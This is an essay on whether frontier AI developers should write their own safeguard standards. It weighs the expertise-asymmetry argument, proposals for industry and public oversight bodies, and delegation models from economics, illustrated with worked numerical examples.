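# Should AI developers set their own safeguard standards because they know their models best?

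## The argument, its premises and its versions

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They use safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or the harm of misuse or misbehaviour, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, or protecting it from theft. A safeguard standard states which safeguards a developer must have, or how well they must work. Who should write these standards is an open question. Some people argue that developers should, because they know far more about their own systems than regulators do, a gap called the expertise asymmetry. Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and banking faced this gap long before today's AI companies existed, and their responses differed.

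In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a strong version of the argument on NBC's *Meet the Press*. Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech*, paraphrased him as believing that no one outside the industry could know the technology well enough to define its "reasonable boundaries" or decide where to put them. Schmidt was less sweeping in the remarks Hetzner quoted directly, where he complained that early government rules are "always written in a restrictive way" and said he would prefer "an agreement among the key players" not to race to the bottom.

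The complaint about restrictive rules has little to do with knowledge, since a regulator that understood a model perfectly might still want tighter limits than its developer. Those who worry about a race to the bottom concede that companies under competitive pressure may choose weaker safeguards than they think right.

Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Whoever writes a safeguard standard needs a close understanding of the models it covers.
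2. Frontier developers have that understanding, and outsiders have much less of it.
3. Outsiders cannot close the gap in time, whether by demanding information, hiring specialists or rewriting rules more often.
4. Developers would use their understanding to set safeguards at about the level the public would want.
5. So developers should write the safeguard standards.

Most of the debate concerns premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 usually goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, because a well-informed party with the wrong aims can write a worse standard than a less informed party with the right ones. The divergence of interests is the gap between the safeguard levels a developer and the public would choose given the same facts. Economists have studied how large this gap can grow before delegation (leaving the decision to the better-informed party) stops being worthwhile.

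Premise 1 is less secure than it looks, since some standards take much more technical knowledge to write than others. A rule that prescribes a training method requires a good deal of knowledge about machine learning, but a rule that a model must not give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon requires little. Premise 2 is only comparative, so developers could know more than everyone else and still know too little. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI came close to saying this in an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

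### Why outsiders know less

Four considerations support premises 2 and 3. Thomas (2026) mentions all four in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, but draws a conclusion that Schmidt would not.

Developers' most obvious advantage is access to information. They hold the details of their training data, training techniques and safety tests, much of which is proprietary. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage fairly directly by requiring companies to disclose that information.

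Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work, is harder to transfer because documents convey only part of it. An engineer who has trained a dozen models may sense that a reassuring result came from a badly built test but be unable to write down a rule for catching the next one. If much of the relevant knowledge is like this, a regulator could receive every file a company owns and still interpret them poorly. The remedy would have to involve people working side by side. Thomas suggests lending laboratory staff to the committees that write audit rules, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

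The argument also draws on the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules for it. Thomas gives the example of a framework designed around GPT-3, which would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalls that Anthropic once saw a high risk that laws written ahead of time would create pointless compliance work and miss the most important dangers. The company therefore first backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers could aim later rules at risks that had become clearer. The pacing problem is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to keep it out of the rules of an agency that can amend them in weeks.

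The last premise is that skilled staff are concentrated in the companies. According to Thomas, government is inflexible about hiring, salaries and management, which makes it hard to attract and keep experts who could interpret a developer's data, even if government had the data. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a national testing body. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as writing that most of its money should come from industry "in order to attract world-class technical talent" and to pay for computing. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates models, has the expertise or the funding to examine increasingly complex systems.

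Of the four, this one depends most on political choice, because legislatures set pay scales and budgets. There is also some risk of circularity, because a government that leaves standards to the companies for lack of in-house specialists who can test their claims has less reason to hire any, and the shortage continues.

### Four tasks inside one claim

Setting a safeguard standard involves at least four tasks: knowing how a model behaves, specifying a safeguard, judging whether the safeguard is adequate, and deciding what risk is acceptable, meaning how much remaining risk may fall on the public. People who make the argument tend to treat "understanding the technology" as a single qualification for all of them.

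Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help a moderately trained person to produce a dangerous pathogen. It trains the model to refuse, and adds a filter that reads each conversation and cuts off suspicious ones. In tests, 2 of every 1,000 determined attempts still get through, while the filter also blocks 1 in 50 legitimate questions from vaccine researchers. A tighter setting would halve the leaks and block 1 in 20 of the legitimate questions. (These numbers are invented.)

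The developer is best placed to produce those figures and probably best placed to design the filter. But whether 2 in 1,000 is adequate depends on how many people will try, how often they can retry, how much laboratory skill they would still need and how many people would die if one of them succeeded. Microbiologists, public health bodies and intelligence services plausibly know more about most of this than an AI company does.

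Even if all of these experts agreed on an estimate of the danger, someone would still have to decide whether it was low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold, under which the risk is unacceptable if a system has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A reader who preferred a threshold of one in a million, or one in a billion, could agree with the paper on every fact about every model. The threshold also applies to each system separately. If twenty systems each sat just below it, the combined yearly probability of such an event would be close to two in a million, and no single developer is in a position to say whether the public should accept that total.

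The developer's figures on blocked vaccine research should inform the decision, because they show how much extra protection would hinder that research. But they don't settle the decision, because many of the people who would bear the risk of an epidemic will never use the model and have no say in what the company does.

Schmidt's phrase "reasonable boundaries" conflates the tasks. Insiders may well know best what a model can do, but "reasonable" is a judgement about how much danger other people should accept. Technical work can involve the same judgement without making it obvious. Thomas imagines an industry rule that requires further testing before release for any model that scores above a set threshold on a biological-risk test. If the results are poor, the company must strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. Whoever picks the threshold makes part of the decision about acceptable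 risk.

### The careful version

The most careful use of the expertise asymmetry comes from people who reject premise 4. In *From Principles to Rules*, a handbook chapter, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, ask how specific the legal requirements on frontier developers should be. Requirements can range from high-level principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. Specific rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that is unsure which behaviour would best serve its aim, but they cost more to enforce and leave companies unsure what they must do.

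Schuett and colleagues treat this as a spectrum, and they expect the right point on it to differ from one requirement to the next. They go through nine safety practices, from model evaluations and security controls to identifiers for AI-generated material, asking how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it. Their overall recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which they label A to G:

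- **A.** Risks from frontier AI change rapidly, and people understand them poorly.
- **B.** Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- **C.** Frontier developers are in the best position to come up with better practices.
- **D.** Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- **E.** Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- **F.** Regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules.
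- **G.** Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

From these assumptions they derive three recommendations. Policymakers should begin by mandating high-level principles for safe development and deployment, along with rules for some requirements. They should make sure that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. And they should urgently build up the regulator's capacity. Over time the approach should probably become more rule-based. They add that a reader who disputes the assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

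Assumptions C and E amount to the expertise asymmetry, so Schuett and colleagues agree with Schmidt about who knows more. They disagree with him on assumption D. Because they accept both that developers know best how to innovate and that developers' interests diverge from the public's, they need a way to use developers' knowledge without trusting their motives, which assumption F provides.

There are decent reasons to believe F. A reviewer has a concrete proposal to work on and can ask for the evidence behind it. A regulator can also compare the practices of several companies, while each company mainly sees its own. But assessing isn't always easier, because noticing what a company has left out of its account may take nearly as much expertise as writing it, and tacit knowledge could matter most in noticing such omissions. F seems most plausible for a regulator with some capable specialists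 and least plausible for one with none, so the other two recommendations depend on the third. If a government passed the principles but neglected the oversight, the result would be close to Schmidt's position in practice, because companies would have a duty to be "safe and secure" but would decide for themselves what that meant.

Assumption G is also a little doubtful. Google can afford lawyers to interpret a vague principle, but a new entrant might prefer a rule it can simply follow.

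The safety case is one way to apply this division of labour. Buhl and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *From Principles to Rules*, define it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The developer writes the argument, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. A complete safety case states the objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence and the conditions under which all of this holds. The developer must show that it followed its own safety policy and explain why following that policy keeps the risk acceptable.

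A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so a developer's knowledge counts in its favour only once the developer has turned that knowledge into an argument someone else can check. Buhl and colleagues see it as a strength that safety cases draw on developers' expertise and let them choose assessment methods that suit the system. They list as an unsolved problem that regulators and developers still have to build enough capacity to review safety cases properly. They also acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so difficult to write or review, that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, and that much of the support comes from practitioners, who mostly consider them effective.

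### One diagnosis, several conclusions

Schmidt wants the companies to write the standard, while Schuett and colleagues want the companies to propose it and a regulator to judge it. Other writers accept the same premise but would give the work to private bodies under public supervision.

In one family of proposals, the state decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball argued for a version he calls "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports the supporters' argument that legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the laboratories do and that government rules become outdated, whereas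 private verifiers work closer to the technology and face competition.

LawAI itself objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a financial motive to be lenient. It would rather require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers assess the risk with their own capital at stake. Thomas doubts that insurers can assess the risk well enough, noting that in cybersecurity the data they need is proprietary, soon out of date and hard to interpret. He also objects to regulatory markets because whoever licenses the verifiers must run its own tests to find out whether their results are valid. The licensing authority then faces an expertise asymmetry with the verifiers, rather than with the developers.

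Legislators have still taken up the idea. LawAI reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

California's SB 813 is law, although LawAI writes that it failed in the 2026 session. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as passed and entered among the state's statutes on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179, and a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, announces the governor's signature. Older descriptions of the bill may be misleading. In April Thomas described a state commission that would license verifiers, which could grant liability benefits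 to the companies they verified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, *SB 813* (2026), still gave a Standards and Safety Commission as the bill's subject. The signed act is titled "Independent verification organizations". According to CIO Dive, it establishes how such organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and a companion act, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

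Thomas proposes that companies regulate one another under supervision. His model is FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms govern themselves. Every broker-dealer must belong to it, and industry fees cover its $1.3 billion budget. It writes binding rules, inspects its members and can permanently expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, sets requirements for FINRA's board and has final authority over its rules. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the agency can reverse them within 60 days. Larger changes often take a few months.

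For AI, Thomas would have Congress create a supervising agency and give the industry role to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that most of the large developers have already joined. Each member would hold a board seat alongside independent directors, and industry fees would let the body pay market wages. He proposes this design because he rejects premise 4. Even a developer with good intentions, he argues, will cut back on safety if its rivals do, and he cites Anthropic, which explained its retreat from a safety commitment by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". Binding rules for everyone would remove that pressure. He admits that a body with perhaps a dozen members, all of them powerful, would need strong independent directors and an agency willing to step in.

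The four arrangements divide the work as follows. In all of them, knowing how the model behaves remains mostly with the developer.

| Arrangement | Specifies the safeguards | Judges whether they are adequate | Sets acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies write the standard | Companies, by agreement | Companies | Companies |
| Companies propose, a regulator judges | Each developer | The regulator, with third parties | Lawmakers and the regulator, through broad principles |
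| Licensed private verifiers decide | Verifiers, through technical standards | Verifiers | The state, through required outcomes |
| Companies regulate one another | The industry body | The industry body, with an agency behind it | The industry body's board, subject to the agency's approval |

### The argument in 2026

Some developers now cite the pace of change as a reason for more public authority, nearly the reverse of how the argument was used before. In his June essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic first backed transparency alone, then says that transparency is no longer enough. His evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with serious consequences for cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants a government agency that can block or withdraw a model, much as aviation authorities can with aircraft, and he wants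 qualified third parties to test models for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Business Times reports that in another essay, on 30 November, he wrote that "everything is happening faster" and asked Congress to let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily.

A company that asks for an outside body to have the power to stop it is hardly claiming that its own judgement is sufficient, which counts against premise 4 whatever the company's motive. The request can be read cynically, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

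The same companies have meanwhile been planning their own standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they began talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan in its present form on 24 September. Citing people familiar with the matter, it describes a body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the three companies hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

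According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body is meant to support third-party testing before release, set norms for reporting incidents, work out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how it would share that work with CAISI. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some in the industry fear that the body could become a barrier to entry.

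The companies had wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it publicly, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. Both the July proposal and the current plan are modeled on FINRA, but Thomas names three features that distinguish a body like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation: statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. As reported, the planned authority has no government oversight, its membership rules are undecided, and its enforcement powers are unstated. It would be much closer to Schmidt's agreement among key players than to FINRA.

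The voluntary White House accord, a separate initiative, involves the government but still lets each company specify its own safeguards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* covers a meeting on 3 December 2026 between officials and six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Because the auditor works for the company whose safeguards it judges, the accord has the conflict of interest that LawAI describes.

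Objections to the industry-led plans are mostly about whose interests they serve. CNA reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his view, everyone accepts the need for guardrails, and the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warning that this could look like "moat digging". Zuckerberg rejects coordination for a different reason. He argues that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, which is premise 4, usually left unstated.

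Two replies from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue for public authority. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that laboratories make decisions in the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, reject both pure self-regulation and strict approval before release. They want Congress to legislate, with a voice for civil society, creators and the people AI affects. That last demand concerns the fourth task, because those groups have no special knowledge of how models behave but have a strong claim to a say in what risks they run.

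In November 2026, Canada, France and four other governments signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed, and that nobody has yet explained how the commitments would be enforced.

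On 10 November, Australia announced a firmer plan, fairly close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers would write and publish their own safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise. The government has not yet published draft legislation or said which companies and models the duties would cover.

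## When it pays to leave a decision to the better informed party

Australia's plan leaves part of the decision with the companies and keeps part for a regulator. Economists call the question of how much to hand over "the delegation problem". A principal has the authority to decide but lacks information held by an agent, who wants a somewhat different outcome. The principal can decide with incomplete information or accept a choice skewed towards the agent's wishes. Delegating is better for the principal when that skew would do less harm than the missing information.

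Here the principal is a regulator acting for the public, and the agent is a frontier developer. The developer's choice of safeguards is skewed because its interests differ from the public's. Safeguards reduce its sales and slow its releases, but it bears only part of the harm if they fail, so even an honest developer could prefer weaker safeguards than the public would.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer. Suppose the level of safeguards a new model needs, θ, is between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest level anyone thinks might be enough (which still includes some safeguards) and 1 is the highest. Before anyone studies the model, every value of θ is equally likely. The developer then learns θ exactly, and the regulator learns nothing.

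The regulator wants the safeguard level to be θ, the level the model needs, while the developer wants θ − b, where b is the divergence between their interests. If b = 0.2, the developer would choose 0.5 for a model that needs 0.7. The public's loss is the squared distance between the adopted level and θ, so a miss of 0.2 produces a loss of 0.04 and a miss of 0.4 produces a loss of 0.16. Excessive safeguards also produce a loss because they block useful work.

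If the regulator sets a rule without the developer's information, its best choice is the midpoint, 0.5. The average squared distance from the midpoint to a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The regulator could instead ask the developer for θ and then decide. If it believed the answer, the developer would report a number 0.2 too low. The regulator would learn to add 0.2 back, the developer would lower its report further, and exact numbers would soon carry no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the informed party reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. With b = 0.2 there are two intervals, which meet at 0.9. The regulator sets 0.45 if it hears "below 0.9" and 0.95 if it hears "above 0.9". A developer whose model needs exactly 0.9 would like 0.7, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason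 to prefer either report. With any other boundary, some developers would gain by misreporting. An interval of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the expected loss, which gives (0.9³ + 0.1³)/12 = 0.061. The developer therefore admits to a serious danger only in the top tenth of cases, and the regulator's expected loss is about a quarter lower than if it had decided with no report.

Under full delegation the developer simply sets θ − 0.2. The level is always 0.2 too low, and the loss is b² = 0.040.

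Now suppose the regulator forbids anything below 0.2 and leaves the rest to the developer. When θ is above 0.4, which happens 60% of the time, the developer's preferred level is above the floor and the loss is still 0.04. In the other 40% of cases, the developer chooses the floor. In those cases θ ranges from 0 to 0.4 and the floor is at the midpoint, so the average loss is 0.4²/12 = 0.0133. The overall average loss is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0133 = 0.029.

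If the regulator knows only whether θ is in the lower or upper half of the scale, it can set the standard at 0.25 or 0.75 without asking anyone. Its loss is then 1/48, or 0.021, a quarter of the loss under the blind rule. If it instead sets a floor of 0.2 for the lower half and 0.7 for the upper half, and lets the developer choose above the floor, the loss is 0.019.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | With b = 0.2 |
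|---|---|---|
| Rule set blind | 1/12 | 0.083 |
| Rule set after hearing the developer's report | 1/48 + b² (for b from 1/12 to 1/4) | 0.061 |
| Full delegation | b² | 0.040 |
| Delegation above a floor at b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.029 |
| Regulator knows which half, sets its own rule | 1/48 | 0.021 |
| Regulator knows which half, sets a floor in each | b² − (8/3)b³ | 0.019 |

### Consultation is weaker than it looks

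The comparison between consulting and delegating favours the developers' side of the argument. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal does better to delegate than to communicate, so long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A small conflict reduces the information the better informed party shares, and this does more harm than the bias in the decisions that party would make itself. If the conflict of interest, b, were only 0.02, the expected loss would be 0.0004 under full delegation and about 0.0065, some sixteen times as much, if the regulator consulted the developer and then decided.

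Organising the consultation better doesn't change this conclusion. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) studied the same model with a neutral mediator who hears the informed party and makes a recommendation that the decision-maker may ignore. (Their informed party wants a higher level, whereas the developer here wants a lower one, so their results apply in mirror image.) No such arrangement can bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.053 in the example. Any fixed number of rounds of direct talks does worse still when b lies between 1/8 and 1/2. A regulator that holds hearings and takes submissions from developers, but cannot check what they say, may therefore get a worse standard than if it let them decide.

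Dessein found that keeping a veto over the better informed party's decisions usually leaves the principal worse off unless their conflict of interest is extreme. In his model, the principal has no independent knowledge with which to judge a proposal. The arrangement Schuett and colleagues favour therefore needs a regulator with some knowledge of its own.

Dessein also identified cases in which the principal does best to give control to an intermediary. An intermediary whose aims lie between the regulator's and the developer's would receive franker reports than the regulator would, and would skew its decisions less than the developer would. This gives some support to licensed verifiers or a supervised industry body. The benefit is small in the example, where the best possible intermediary has a divergence of about 0.145 and reduces the loss only from 0.040 to 0.038.

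### What a floor can and cannot do

Full delegation beats a blind rule only when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. Delegation above a floor beats the blind rule for any b below 1/2, and beats full delegation for any positive b. Bengt Holmström first set out the delegation problem in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts his proof that with evenly distributed needs, squared losses and a constant bias, the best arrangement lets the agent choose freely within an interval. Melumad and Shibano extended the result in 1991 to biases that vary with the facts, and *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gave a general account of how much discretion to leave the agent. Goltsman and colleagues showed that even a binding rule that uses chance cannot improve on the floor in the example.

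The floor is attractive because the regulator needs to know the developer's interests to set it, but not the facts about each model. It also tolerates mistakes. If the regulator sets the floor at 0.2, believing that is the value of b, and b is really 0.3, the loss is 0.057, compared with 0.054 under the right floor and 0.090 with none. Developers may also differ in ways the regulator can't observe. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* proves that one limit for every agent is still best in that case if large errors hurt the principal enough. Banking regulators have used a floor of roughly this kind under the capital requirements that banks calculate for themselves.

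But the floor raises safeguards only for the less dangerous models. In the example, it changes nothing once θ passes 0.4, and a model that needs 0.7 still gets 0.5. Minimum security controls for every frontier developer would stop the worst neglect, but they wouldn't make anyone more careful with the most dangerous models. To raise safeguards on those, the regulator has to know which models are dangerous.

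### How much the regulator's own knowledge is worth

The regulator that could tell only which half of its range θ lay in did almost twice as well by setting its own rule as by deferring to the developer, who knew θ exactly. A large gap in expertise is therefore not enough to justify deference. A developer can know far more than a regulator and still be the wrong party to decide, if the regulator knows enough that its remaining ignorance does less harm than the developer's differing interests would.

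In-house expertise also reduces how far a regulator's interests can diverge from the developers' before it should stop deferring to them. A regulator with no information of its own should prefer full delegation to its own rule when the divergence, b, is below 0.29. That threshold falls to 0.14 if the regulator knows which half of the range contains the right standard, and to 0.07 if it knows which quarter. Each time the regulator halves the range it is unsure about, the divergence it can tolerate also halves. Delegation is still better when the divergence is small enough. At b = 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.010 under full delegation and 0.021 under the half-informed regulator's own rule.

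Developers' knowledge is still worth using at b = 0.2, but it helps less. With a floor in each half, the developer chooses freely only when θ is between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.9, which is a fifth of all cases, and the improvement is small, from 0.021 to 0.019.

### When the developer is unsure too

So far the developer has known θ exactly, which is generous. Suppose instead that its tests give an estimate that is right on average but leaves a residual variance u, meaning that the squared error of the estimate averages u. The developer sets its estimate minus b. Its choice now misses θ by b plus a random error, and because the errors average out to zero, the expected loss is b² + u. A regulator that acts on its own estimate, with residual variance v, loses v. Full delegation therefore wins only if

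b² + u < v.

Deferring to the developer is better only if its advantage in knowledge, v − u, exceeds b², where v is the regulator's uncertainty about the model, u is the developer's, and b is the divergence between their interests. If the regulator knows nothing about the model (v = 0.083) and b = 0.2, u can be at most 0.043. The developer must therefore remove nearly half of the initial uncertainty before deferring to it is better than a rule set in complete ignorance. If nobody understands a model well, u and v are close together, and even a small divergence of interests makes delegation the worse choice. How large u is for frontier developers is an empirical question, and the 2026 incidents with their own agents are directly relevant to it.

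Overconfidence is worse than random error because it adds to b before the sum is squared. A developer that wants safeguards 0.2 lower than the public does, and sincerely underestimates the level needed by 0.1, will set them 0.3 too low. The public's loss is then 0.09, which is more than under the blind rule. The regulator does not need to decide whether the shortfall came from optimism or self-interest, since the effect is the same.

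The residual variance also depends on how much effort the developer puts into studying its model. Ball and Gao model an agent who initially knows no more than the principal but can put effort into an experiment that may reveal the truth. Discretion encourages this research, because an agent with little control over the decision gains little from knowing more. When the agent's bias is small, the principal does best to limit how far the agent can go in the direction it favours and also to forbid choices close to the one it would make without the experiment. A regulator applying this result to safeguards would reject the standard middling package that a developer would adopt if it had not tested its model. Ball and Gao assume that the principal can't observe the agent's effort, but a regulator that can require particular tests and check that they took place has a more direct way to get the research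 done.

### When the regulator can learn only from the firm

The worked example did not explain where the regulator's knowledge came from. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) examines where it might come from. In his model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm or industry. The domain is complex, by which he means that knowledge of what different policies would do is concentrated in the firm. The agency has no specialists or research of its own, so it can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself.

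McCarty's main result is that the more complex the policy, the more the outcome leans towards what the firm prefers. An agency that understands only the measures it has watched the firm try has little basis for requiring anything else, so this can happen without bribery. On this account, a government that relied on developers' published safety frameworks to learn about safeguards would end up with rules much like those frameworks, even if it had set out to be independent.

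He also finds that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use that investment to impose rules the firm dislikes. A regulator may therefore have less to learn from a company that it has good reason to distrust. For example, a developer might hesitate to build a good test for dangerous capabilities if the regulator would use a bad result to hold back the developer's products.

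Both predictions assume that the agency has no other source of knowledge, so they are warnings about a regulator that never hires specialists or tests models itself. A regulator can also write rules that take less inside knowledge to enforce. McCarty's earlier chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* begins with the debate over financial reform after the 2007 crisis, when some reformers wanted to break up large banks or separate investment banking from commercial banking. Enforcing such a separation takes much less expertise than judging how a bank measures its risks, although the rule will probably also forbid some harmless business.

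### Who should fill in the law

Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, also start from the industry's knowledge but reach a conclusion more favourable to companies. In their model, a legislature first passes a skeletal law whose effects are uncertain. Once the effects are known, the right to write supplementary rules belongs to the government under government regulation and to producers under self-regulation. In either case the two sides bargain over the final rule, and consumers take no part. Producers can adjust rules more cheaply because they know the business and work less formally, but putting them in charge strengthens their bargaining position.

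Self-regulation gives higher social welfare when

σ²/(p − c)² + ¾α² − ½α > 0.

Here σ² measures how unpredictable the law's effects are, p and c are the levels of regulation that producers and consumers prefer, and α is the weight the government gives to consumers, from 0 to 1. For a government that weighs both sides equally, the condition holds when σ exceeds a quarter of the distance between p and c. Great uncertainty and modest disagreement both strengthen the case for leaving the decision to the producers. The case is also stronger under a "populist" government, meaning one that gives consumers too much weight, because the producers' influence pulls the rule back towards the middle.

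This is a more exact version of the pacing problem argument, with a high σ² representing a fast-changing technology. It depends on Grajzl and Murrell's assumption that self-regulation is the more flexible regime. They note that a government with the same flexibility would achieve the same welfare, so their case for self-regulation would fail if a specialist agency could revise its rules as quickly and cheaply as the companies could.

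The self-regulators in the model also work under a law that the legislature has already passed, and they negotiate with a government that can press for changes. The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would reportedly have no government oversight, so the model provides little support for it.

Grajzl and Murrell conclude that governments more often keep rule-making when they should delegate it than the reverse. Their evidence is mostly about which regime governments choose. For example, the model predicts more self-regulation in common-law countries than in civil-law ones, and data on alcohol advertising support this. But those data cannot show whether the self-regulated advertising was better for the public.

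### What the models leave out

Squared losses treat a shortfall and an excess of the same size as equally bad. This is hard to accept for safeguards against catastrophe, since an excess inconveniences customers while a shortfall may kill people who never used the model. Suppose shortfalls count four times as much. Full delegation at b = 0.2 then gives a loss of 0.16, because the developer always falls short. A regulator without the developer's information would cautiously set its rule at 2/3 instead of 1/2, for a loss of 0.148. Such a rule does better than full delegation once shortfalls count more than about 3.6 times as much as excesses. A floor still helps, but the best one rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and brings the loss to 0.096.

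Even that adjustment assumes losses of moderate size. Some harms have fat tails, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the expected damage. An average over ordinary cases is then a poor guide. The company's own interests also become less reliable as the stakes rise, because it can't pay out more than it owns. Interests might diverge slightly over everyday misuse and very widely over an engineered epidemic. Ball and Gao report Melumad and Shibano's finding that when the bias varies strongly enough with the facts, the principal should permit just two choices instead of a range. For AI, that might mean an ordinary level of safeguards and a strict one, with nothing in between for a developer to bargain over.

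The models also assume a single firm, or an industry that acts as one, and Grajzl and Murrell state that they do not examine industrial structure. Frontier developers compete, and Thomas stresses the pressure to match rivals' cuts to safeguards. That pressure makes full delegation worse than b² suggests and a common minimum standard more useful. Having several firms also lets the regulator compare their accounts, though this helps less if the firms agree beforehand on what to tell it.

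In Crawford and Sobel's model, the informed party sends messages that nobody can verify. A developer also has test results and incident logs, which it may be able to withhold but could not easily fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces models of this second situation to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. With such evidence, a regulator can learn something from a developer's silence. A developer that can prove its model needs few safeguards will do so, which leaves the regulator to suspect the silent ones. The safest of those then have a reason to publish too, and so on until only the developer of the most dangerous model stays silent. This reasoning fails if the regulator can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Requiring every developer to run certain tests and record having run them would remove that doubt.

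## Nuclear power: a regulator that began with the experts

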